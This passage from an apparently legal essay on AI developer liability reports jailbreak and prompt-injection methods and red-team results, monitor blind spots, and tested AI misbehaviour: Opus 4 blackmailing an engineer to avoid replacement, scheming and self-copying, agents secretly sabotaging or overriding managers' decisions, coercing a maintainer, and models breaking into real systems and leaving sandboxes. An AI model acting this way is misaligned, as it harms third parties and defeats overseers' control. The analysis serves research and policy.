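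Which model looks better therefore depends on the scoring. Opus 5.5 scores about 6 points higher on simple accuracy. If each error subtracts one point, Carbon leads by 6. With the 3-point penalty from the earlier example, Carbon leads by roughly 44 to 14. A developer that advertises accuracy has a reason to prefer Opus 5.5, even though it makes more than three times as many errors as Carbon.

### Whether a safer design is available

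At first, the gap resembles the evidence in *Benavides* that a competitor, General Motors, had already sold a safer design, Super Cruise. Google's models are tested on the same benchmarks and sold to the same customers as OpenAI's, but guess far less. That undermines any claim that competition forces every developer to release a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On this measure, an expert would also find it hard to repeat the testimony that OpenAI leads the industry.

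A plaintiff would still have trouble using these figures. A jury would have to judge the ChatGPT of May 2023 against what developers could build then, not against models from 2026. The test also covers expert knowledge, and a model that declines to answer obscure legal questions might still generate a false claim that a radio host committed a crime. Google is the defendant in *Starbuck*, *Wolf River* and the Munich case, which all concern its older systems.

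Abstaining also means withholding some correct answers. Opus 5.5 may have guessed some of the 6 extra questions it got right. A programmer who can test a suggestion in seconds would rather have an answer that is 60% likely to be right than none, and a doctor considering rare diagnoses might too. A model can give such users its best guess and say how confident it is, which would keep most of the benefit. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would not reward the added honesty.

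The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, and Kalai and colleagues concede that setting a penalty based on real-world harm for every question would be impractical. Setting a threshold seems easier for accusations against named people. A guess that somebody is an embezzler is almost worthless to the user and can do great damage, so a developer could require a source before its model makes such a claim, or have it decline. Musser and colleagues cite a report from December 2024 that certain names made ChatGPT stop mid-answer. Filtering names is a crude precaution, since it also blocks answers about everyone who shares the name, but it takes little effort. Walters did not show that OpenAI should have taken even this kind of precaution.

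## Safeguards known to be breakable: jailbreaks and prompt injection

Unlike hallucinations, jailbreaks and prompt injections are deliberate attacks, so the developer can blame an attacker when one leads to harm. But developers know before every release that some attacks will succeed. The more careful developers measure how often, publish the figures and release the model anyway.

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its safeguards should refuse, such as helping to write malware. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it against the user's interest. For example, a hidden instruction in an email might cause an AI agent summarising a user's messages to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger.

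Blaming misuse is less useful to a developer after a prompt injection than after a jailbreak. A company can ban someone who jailbreaks its model or report them to the police. Banning the user after a prompt injection would only punish the victim, and the outsider who wrote the hidden instruction probably has no account to suspend.

### Why the attacks keep working

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusals. The model then usually refuses, but attackers can look for wording so unlike the examples that it complies. Many developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, so that an attacker has to fool both the model and the classifiers.

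Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on a wide range of forbidden requests, because serious crimes take many steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If safeguards independently stop each harmful exchange with probability q, the chance of getting through n of them in a row is

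(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 80%, an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through once, a 0.8% chance of doing so three times in a row, and about a one in ten million chance of doing so ten times in a row. Attackers can retry, so in practice the safeguards mostly make attacks harder and more likely to be detected. These figures don't hold for a universal jailbreak, because an attacker who gets through once can use the same method again.

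Prompt injection exploits a different weakness: the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information. Developers train models to put the user's instructions first, but the training again produces only a tendency to do so.

### How hard jailbreaks are to find

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. With the developers' cooperation, its experts pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the developers forbid. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (UK government, December 2025), the institute says it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

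Some models' safeguards now take much more effort to break. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. That is still only about one working day for an expert, though the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers one pair of models in one of the best-defended areas.

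More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in attack resistance. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences and which models it chose to protect. That supports the negligence explanation more than the view that weak safeguards are an unavoidable stage in the technology.

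Safeguards against hacking were still fragile in 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from testing how effective the final version was, so OpenAI had no independent proof that the update fixed the flaw.

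The pattern continued with GPT-5.6 that July. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones it heard about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. After spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI wrote that some probably exist for any model.

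The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that they broke both xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred, which suggests that the weakest model cost less than about $140 to break.

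A price of $14,000 would deter a teenager or a petty fraudster, but not a ransomware gang hoping for a million dollars. The figure is also based only on FAR.AI's own attacks, and someone else may know a cheaper one.

OpenAI says its later model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. The model still fails to refuse about one in twelve of these requests, though classifiers should catch some of them.

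### Browser agents and their published failure rates

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic offered 1,000 paying subscribers a preview of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model click and type in the user's browser. The company published its prompt injection test results at the same time. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, hidden instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Before the new safeguards, one malicious email got the model to delete the user's messages without asking.

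Anthropic released the product knowing that about one in nine of its test attacks worked. But it told users this, limited the preview to a small group, blocked the agent from financial sites and required the agent to ask permission before risky actions such as purchases. It argued that only real use would reveal attacks its testers had not imagined.

By November 2025, Anthropic had reduced the attack success rate to about 1% with a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, against a simulated attacker that could adapt and try each scenario 100 times. It opened the extension to many more subscribers and warned that 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. The improvement is real but hard to quantify because the August and November tests differed.

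A 1% success rate may be low for an individual user, who may never encounter such an attack, but high for an outsider targeting many agents at once. At that rate, an outsider who plants an instruction where 100,000 agents will read it could take over 1,000 of them.

OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. The next day its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". In December the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, would probably never be solved completely. It described an attack, found by its automated tester, in which a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI said it had since strengthened the agent against such attacks.

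OpenAI's scores on known prompt injections have improved quickly since then. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports how well successive models resisted instructions hidden in connected apps, such as email, and a harder set of attacks that arrive through web searches and other software tools:

| Model | Connected apps | Search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
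| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

A perfect score on known attacks doesn't mean that a model will resist new ones. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2026 by adding results from GPT-Red, an attacking model it had trained to keep inventing new injections. On this harder set, Terra, a cheaper version of GPT-5.6, scored 94.6%, slightly better than Sol, so better protection evidently doesn't require the most expensive model.

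Prompt injection is an unusually clear case of a known flaw. The developers had measured failure rates, and their own security staff said publicly that they had no complete solution. Their warnings were more candid than most, but warnings help less with prompt injection than with hallucinations, where a reader can check a suspicious claim, as Riehl did in *Walters*. Injected instructions can be hidden, so users can hardly watch for them, especially if they are using the agent to avoid reading the page themselves.

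### DeepSeek and models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could change GPT-5.5's safeguards after learning of a jailbreak because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. The UK AI Security Institute explains that users can then cheaply undo the model's refusal training and switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't patch the copies. The developer also can't withdraw those copies if it discovers a flaw, as it could withdraw a hosted model.

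In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In prompt injection tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

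The Commerce Department promotes American AI, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign models, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Researchers at Cisco, an American network company, had reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's original R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests in their test. When DeepSeek released R1-0528 four months later, it had public notice that its safeguards were weak. Openness may not explain the whole gap, since one of CAISI's four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight.

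Safeguards are easy to strip from a downloaded model, so researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous skills by removing harmful material from their training data. The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that this can prevent some harmful abilities while preserving benign ones, though it is unclear how precisely the method can separate the two. Someone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

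Filtering seems more promising for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, than for hacking, which depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model that understands software can often figure out how to break it, and removing that understanding would ruin the model for its customers.

General progress can also raise a model's dangerous abilities by more than filtering lowers them. Suppose a developer's last model scored 30% on a hacking test and its new one would score 90% without filtering. If filtering cuts the new score to 80%, the developer has taken a real precaution, but the new model is still far better at hacking than the last one. If the developer hosts the model, it can respond by monitoring use or limiting access, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights.

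Open weights have advantages. Researchers can study the model, hospitals can run it without sending patient records to another company, and nobody can switch it off. Open weights also limit what other developers' caution can achieve. The institute reported in late 2025, using outside data, that open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones. Strong safeguards on a closed model therefore give defenders time to repair their systems before everyone has the same abilities. The institute calls this time an "adaptation buffer".

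### When an attack should excuse the developer

A jailbreak is an intervening act, and a developer can argue that it breaks the chain of causation because the user deliberately defeated a safeguard. The driver's reach for his phone in *Benavides* was also an intervening act, but Tesla's argument was weaker because the driver was only careless.

Krook accepts the defence but would limit it. Under his proposal for English law, the developer would have to identify the user, prove that this person had jailbroken the model, and possibly show that the model had sufficient safeguards. He thinks it would be unconscionable for a company to build weak safeguards and then blame the users who bypass them, so only sophisticated jailbreaks should count as an excuse.

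A developer has less excuse when its safeguards are easier to get around. Sometimes no attack is necessary. Grok undressed people in photos when users simply asked. Krook describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in which researchers posed as people planning violence, and eight of ten chatbots helped them in more than half of their answers. A developer has little more excuse if someone can jailbreak its model in ten minutes with a public technique, particularly if its own testers had tried that technique. It has a far stronger excuse if the jailbreak requires a new technique and takes an expert seven hours.

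Krook cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese hackers had jailbroken Claude and used it against about thirty targets, with a few successes. The hackers' skill does not show that the jailbreak was difficult, because professionals will use a crude trick if it works. A court would therefore need to examine the jailbreak itself.

Difficulty also changes over time. Once the person who spent seven hours finding a technique posts it online, anyone can copy it in a minute. It would make sense to judge an attack's sophistication as of the day it caused harm, and to ask when the developer learned of the technique and how fast it responded. Under that rule, a company that ignored a public jailbreak for a month could no longer defend itself by citing how hard the jailbreak was to invent.

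The sophistication test works less well for prompt injections. Here too a criminal intervenes, but the developer sold the user an agent to read untrusted material, where attacks are the obvious danger. Similarly, businesses that store customers' data badly can be liable even though a thief took it. A published attack rate makes it very hard for a developer to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, so the dispute would be about whether it took reasonable precautions. That could discourage companies from publishing their rates, unless courts were harsher on companies that hadn't measured them.

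Krook acknowledges that his proposed offence of bypassing guardrails might apply to people who do it for research. The institute and FAR.AI found these flaws by jailbreaking, so such a law would need a clear exemption for them.

### Claude Fable 5 and the case against recalls

The usual objection to tougher rules is that nobody can build an unbreakable model, so banning breakable models would ban all of them. The US government came close to testing this argument in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the government, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the model down for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had given to selected partners.

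The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It argues that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments".

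Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The models came back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

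Most of the public evidence that the jailbreak was minor comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But its general argument is right, and the UK institute's results independently support it. If experts can break every system they test, a rule against releasing breakable models would block every release. Judge Cason made a similar point in *Walters* when she refused to treat every hallucination as negligence.

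The argument does not excuse a company whose safeguards are much weaker than its competitors'. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that a universal jailbreak costs at least $14,000 against two developers' safeguards, which suggests that other developers could build safeguards that strong. A regulator could require safeguards about as strong as the best in use without banning anything useful. The rule would have to apply to every developer, or the careful ones would bear the cost alone.

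Classifiers also block many innocent people. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it will correctly block 99 and wrongly block 9,999. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving what it calls a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier that ended the dispute interrupts ordinary programming more often. Many of the people it interrupts will be security staff trying to fix their own software.

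Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are drafting a scale to help companies and governments agree on which jailbreaks are serious. In Anthropic's published draft, a jailbreak gets points for how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4. A technique that is already public gets the maximum points for being easy to find, while one that takes specialists months to find gets none.

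A court could use the last two measures to decide whether a jailbreak was sophisticated. The measure of what a jailbreak adds is more troubling. If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, the score is zero and the assessment stops there. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but as a test of blame it would let every developer excuse itself by pointing to the others' models, and each new open-weight release would lower the standard for all of them.

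### Limiting the damage

If a developer can't remove the flaw, it can still reduce the harm by restricting who uses the model, limiting what an agent may do, or detecting attacks sooner.

Restricting access mainly helps against jailbreaks. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive help with hacking and biology for vetted users, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5, as it had with Claude Mythos Preview. Fewer people can then try to misuse the dangerous abilities, and the developer knows who they are. But a small security firm or university laboratory without the right connections may wait a long time for help that a large company already has. Vetting also does almost nothing to prevent prompt injection, because vetted users can be victims too.

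The best protection against prompt injection is to give the agent fewer powers. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and a way to send information out. An attacker can steal data from such an agent by hiding instructions in the untrusted material. Removing any one of the three blocks that kind of theft, even if the model would follow the attacker's instructions.

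In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such limits. They gave six agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted control of their own virtual computers, and invited twenty researchers to attack them for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or damaged their own systems. Others resisted, and one attempt to inject instructions into several agents at once failed. The experiment shows that these failures can happen but does not measure how common they are. Blame is also harder to assign because the people who set up the agents, not the models' developers, chose their permissions.

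Permissions are hard to restrict because agents need them to be useful. For example, an assistant has to read email to answer it. Asking the user for confirmation is a compromise that would have prevented the deletion in Anthropic's test. But people who see twenty such requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

Monitoring can help against both attacks. OpenAI runs a quick classifier over every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a second model, which can block the answer. On deliberately difficult test cases, the system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy that it says has hurt it with customers. Monitoring works best against long attacks, because a monitor that misses one step may still catch the next. It is less useful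 against a hijacked agent, which may need only one step to send a password to a stranger.

A monitor's reliability also depends on what it can see. The UK institute tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could secretly do something unwanted while working on a legitimate task, much as a hijacked agent would. According to OpenAI's system card, monitors that saw only the model's actions were far less reliable than those that could also read its reasoning. Developers often show customers only a summary of that reasoning, or none. If the customer sees only the actions, the developer is much better placed to catch the attack and has a weaker excuse for not monitoring.

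## Claude Opus 4: a model released with its misbehaviour published

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted harmfully without an attacker using a jailbreak or prompt injection, and in one simulation it regularly blackmailed an engineer. Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 and published the results the same day in a system card of about 120 pages. Fortune contrasted this with Google and OpenAI, which had recently drawn criticism for late or missing system cards.

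### Apollo Research's advice

Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Opus 4. Apollo gives a model a goal in a fictional workplace, then lets it discover that the company's plans conflict with that goal. Some versions also tell the model that nothing matters except the goal. Apollo records how often the model "schemes", or secretly works against the people in charge.

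In the most extreme transcript, the early version of Opus 4 was defending an animal welfare policy at a fictional farming company. It forged a binding legal commitment with fake signatures, hid backup copies of model files, and wrote a script to keep restoring its preferred settings. The plan would probably have failed, partly because the model set up the script incorrectly.

Apollo told Anthropic that this version used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

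Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. According to its *System Card* (2025), early versions were far too willing to obey harmful system prompts. If the prompt suggested it, they would try to buy fentanyl or weapons-grade nuclear material, or help plan a terrorist attack. Staff then found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other training changes, and the final model very rarely obeyed such prompts.

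Anthropic therefore did not release the version that Apollo had warned about. Before launch, it tested the final version on similar scenarios of its own rather than having Apollo's tests repeated, and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market.

The following month, Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compared the released model with the early one. The released model schemed about half as often when its instructions gave it a goal without urging it on, or gave it no goal at all, though still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the instructions pushed the goal hard, the rate did not change significantly. Anthropic's repairs had worked best in the situations closest to ordinary use, but its description of the final model was a little generous, and repeating the tests before launch would have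 been an easy precaution.

It might not have changed the decision, because Apollo was unsure whether its own advice had been right. Apollo had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards the company would add, and found it hard to predict real behaviour from such artificial tests. It wrote that it had meant a "soft recommendation" to investigate the scheming and do more safety training first, which Anthropic mostly did.

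### The blackmail test

In Anthropic's best-known test, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different.

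The testers had deliberately restricted its options. Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but in this scenario it could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Accepting was the right choice, so the restriction doesn't excuse the model. It does make 84% a poor guide to ordinary use, where

blackmail attempts = tasks × share of tasks that create such a situation × blackmail rate in that situation

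If agents perform a billion tasks and one in 100 million puts the agent in this position, a rate of 84% would mean about eight attempts. If one in a million does, it would mean 840. The test measured only the 84% rate, and nobody knew how often the situation would arise. One of the researchers, quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thought such behaviour hadn't appeared in practice because most agents had limited permissions, and often could read emails but not send them. The risk therefore depends partly on what customers later allow their agents to do.

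The same researcher reported that Claude blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded the scenario was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded the scenario was a test.

In June 2025 Anthropic published results for rival models in a similar test. Fortune reported blackmail rates of 96% for Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. This supports the alignment explanation, because five companies trained these models separately and none intended them to blackmail anyone. A plaintiff could not point to a competitor with a safer design, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* did with Super Cruise. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments of any company's models, according to a statement reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

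A less famous result is a clearer example of a known flaw. When testers told Opus 4 that it had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers without permission, it generally kept setting itself up to run independently. Anthropic found that its normal training barely penalised this, added a fix very late, and acknowledged that the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". Anthropic released the model because Opus 4 rarely started such attempts and the company believed its security would stop them.

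### Why Anthropic released the model

Anthropic wrote that it had found "concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions" but did not consider this behavior a major new risk. The model showed no consistent hidden goal, generally preferred to behave safely, and was bad at misbehaving unnoticed. When testers told it to do something harmful secretly during another task, it kept mentioning the secret task in its visible reasoning. Anthropic judged the model about as likely to misbehave as earlier Claude models but accepted that a more capable model with more powerful tools could be somewhat riskier.

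Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required tests in areas such as weapons, hacking and autonomy. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided which level of safeguards the model needed. The policy did not require tests for blackmail or deception, so Anthropic's executives had no agreed threshold for judging worrying results in those areas. OpenAI had been in the same position with GPT-4o a month earlier.

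Anthropic chose AI Safety Level 3 for Opus 4, a stricter level than for any earlier Claude model, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The blackmail was not the reason. Anthropic described the new classifiers, monitoring and rewards for reporting jailbreaks as "narrowly focused" on those weapons, and they would not have stopped an agent from threatening an engineer.

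The accompanying security measures were aimed at thieves, but some would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. If a model's parameters filled a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take about 28 hours, which would give staff time to notice.

When testers told Opus 4 to "act boldly" and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing, it sometimes locked users out of their systems or emailed the police and the press. Anthropic advised customers to be cautious with such instructions because the model might act on incomplete or misleading information.

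### The case for releasing imperfect models

Developers argue that some faults appear only in real use. The evidence from Opus 4 is mixed. In a later risk report, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that the model tended to affirm users' delusions in long enough conversations, although the system card had reported no serious sycophancy. But Anthropic found this in a larger set of simulated conversations, which it could have run before the release. A limited release can also reveal much of what a full one would, at less risk, if the developer looks for the right things, which OpenAI did not do when it trialled its sycophantic update.

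Publication also helps others prepare. Anthropic released the methods behind its blackmail test so that other researchers could use them, and customers who had read the system card knew not to tell Opus 4 to act boldly when it had access to company email. This supports publishing the findings more than releasing the model, since a company can publish findings about a model without releasing it.

Opus 4 beat OpenAI's latest models on a software engineering benchmark, so delaying its release would have kept a better tool from many programmers. But they would have gone on using older models in the meantime, so a month's delay would have deprived them only of a month of the new model's improvement over the old ones. That is much less than the total value of AI, which companies like to cite.

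In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) described an angry public reaction to the Claude Opus 4 system card and worried that other companies would respond by publishing less. Anthropic hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which its openness pressures competitors to publish more.

An example with invented numbers shows how the law could discourage testing. Suppose a test costs $1 million and there is a 50% chance that the model has a certain flaw, which would cost $15 million to repair. The company would pay $10 million in damages if it released the flawed model without knowing about the flaw, and $30 million if it knew.

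- Without the test, the company expects to pay 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million.
- With the test, it would repair any flaw it found, and expects to pay $1 million + 0.5 × $15 million = $8.5 million.

The company saves money by not testing. If courts also charged $30 million to a company that had skipped an obvious test, skipping it would cost an expected $15 million, and the company would test. The law can therefore punish knowing releases without discouraging tests, as long as it punishes wilful ignorance about as severely.

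### Objections to release with disclosure

A system card is also evidence against the company that published it. Anyone blackmailed by an Opus 4 agent could show a jury the card's date, the blackmail rate it reported and Anthropic's decision to release the model anyway. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to work much harder to show what Tesla knew. But Anthropic could also use the card to show that it had looked for faults, repaired some and warned customers. That would make the company look much less reckless, which matters for punitive damages.

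A sensible rule would let plaintiffs use published test results to prove what a company knew, and would give the company credit for publishing them. Lawmakers could protect companies further by barring plaintiffs from using the results at all, much as American rules restrict evidence of repairs made after an accident. But a company could then publish a lethal flaw and sell the model without fear of the results being used against it in court.

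Most users can't judge a 120-page technical report. Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who supports publication but says that the people who need this information are "a minority in the world". They can explain it to everyone else, but important details get lost. Headlines in May 2025 said that the model "resorted to blackmail", and a reader could easily miss that the testers had left it only one other option. A system card is therefore useful to researchers and regulators, but it is weak evidence that customers accepted the risk.

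The people most at risk may not be customers. In the blackmail scenario, the victim is an engineer who might never have heard of the system card and could not have declined the risk. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, was not the user either. No developer could ask permission from everyone its model might affect. A public body usually sets the rules on their behalf instead, but none approved the release of Opus 4.

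### How later Claude models behave

Anthropic has since made "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). A model that does well on a familiar test may do worse in new situations, so Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote new scenarios.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment, and its managers overrule it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model did so secretly, but several blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2. This is an improvement on deception because people can reverse a change they know about, but the agents still overrode their managers. The researchers had searched for scenarios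 that made models misbehave, and they warn against using the rates to rank models.

They also describe an incident outside the laboratory. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, and a volunteer who maintains it rejected the change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was coercion of someone who had never agreed to deal with the agent, though it was not blackmail over a secret and the agent was not facing replacement.

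### Break-ins during tests in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. In all four, an outside company had built a hacking exercise, and the instructions said that the model had no internet access. The exercise was misconfigured, so the model did have access. OpenAI had reported a comparable incident nine days before Anthropic's disclosure.

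The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon the exercise, but a faulty command prevented it.

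Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic decided that it had taken those statements too much at face value. It judged the behaviour misaligned, citing recklessness and biased reasoning in which the models explained away evidence that the targets were real. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time.

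In another experiment, researchers replayed part of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might be real, but was about as likely to continue as before. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

A misconfigured test and a misaligned model both contributed. Anthropic believes that nothing would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. It had also run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. But misconfiguration can't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

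The four models stuck to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide their actions, but the record of the January incident was in Anthropic's files for about seven months before anyone noticed it. Like the flagged messages in *Raine*, this raises the question of whether a company counts as knowing what is in its own records. Anthropic has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

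### Whether the published tests predicted the break-ins

Anthropic wrote that its tests before release "did not anticipate" these incidents, and that it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Earlier system cards had described milder versions of both problems. In one, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic therefore knew about the type of fault but had no specific warning of how severe it would be or where it would appear.

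The blackmail test was little help because it measured what a model does to avoid replacement, and these models were only trying to finish an exercise. The self-copying result was more relevant, because in it Opus 4 continued a harmful project that it believed it had already begun. Anthropic found a similar tendency to continue in Mythos 5. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

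Anthropic has since built simulations of the incidents. In the first, the model faces a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In the second, it has a programming task that it can't complete without leaving its sandbox, the isolated environment it is supposed to work in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
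| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5. But they do somewhat worse on harmful actions than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so most of the apparent progress comes from comparing them with Mythos 5, an unusually bad model. The drop in attempts to leave the sandbox is more convincing. Anthropic warns that the automated tester provokes misbehaviour and that the exact rates are unreliable.

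It is also hard to know whether the artificial setting made the models behave better or worse in these tests. In the blackmail test, Claude behaved worse when it thought the scenario was real, but in the hacking simulation, the models took severely harmful actions only when they claimed, correctly, that at least part of it was fake.

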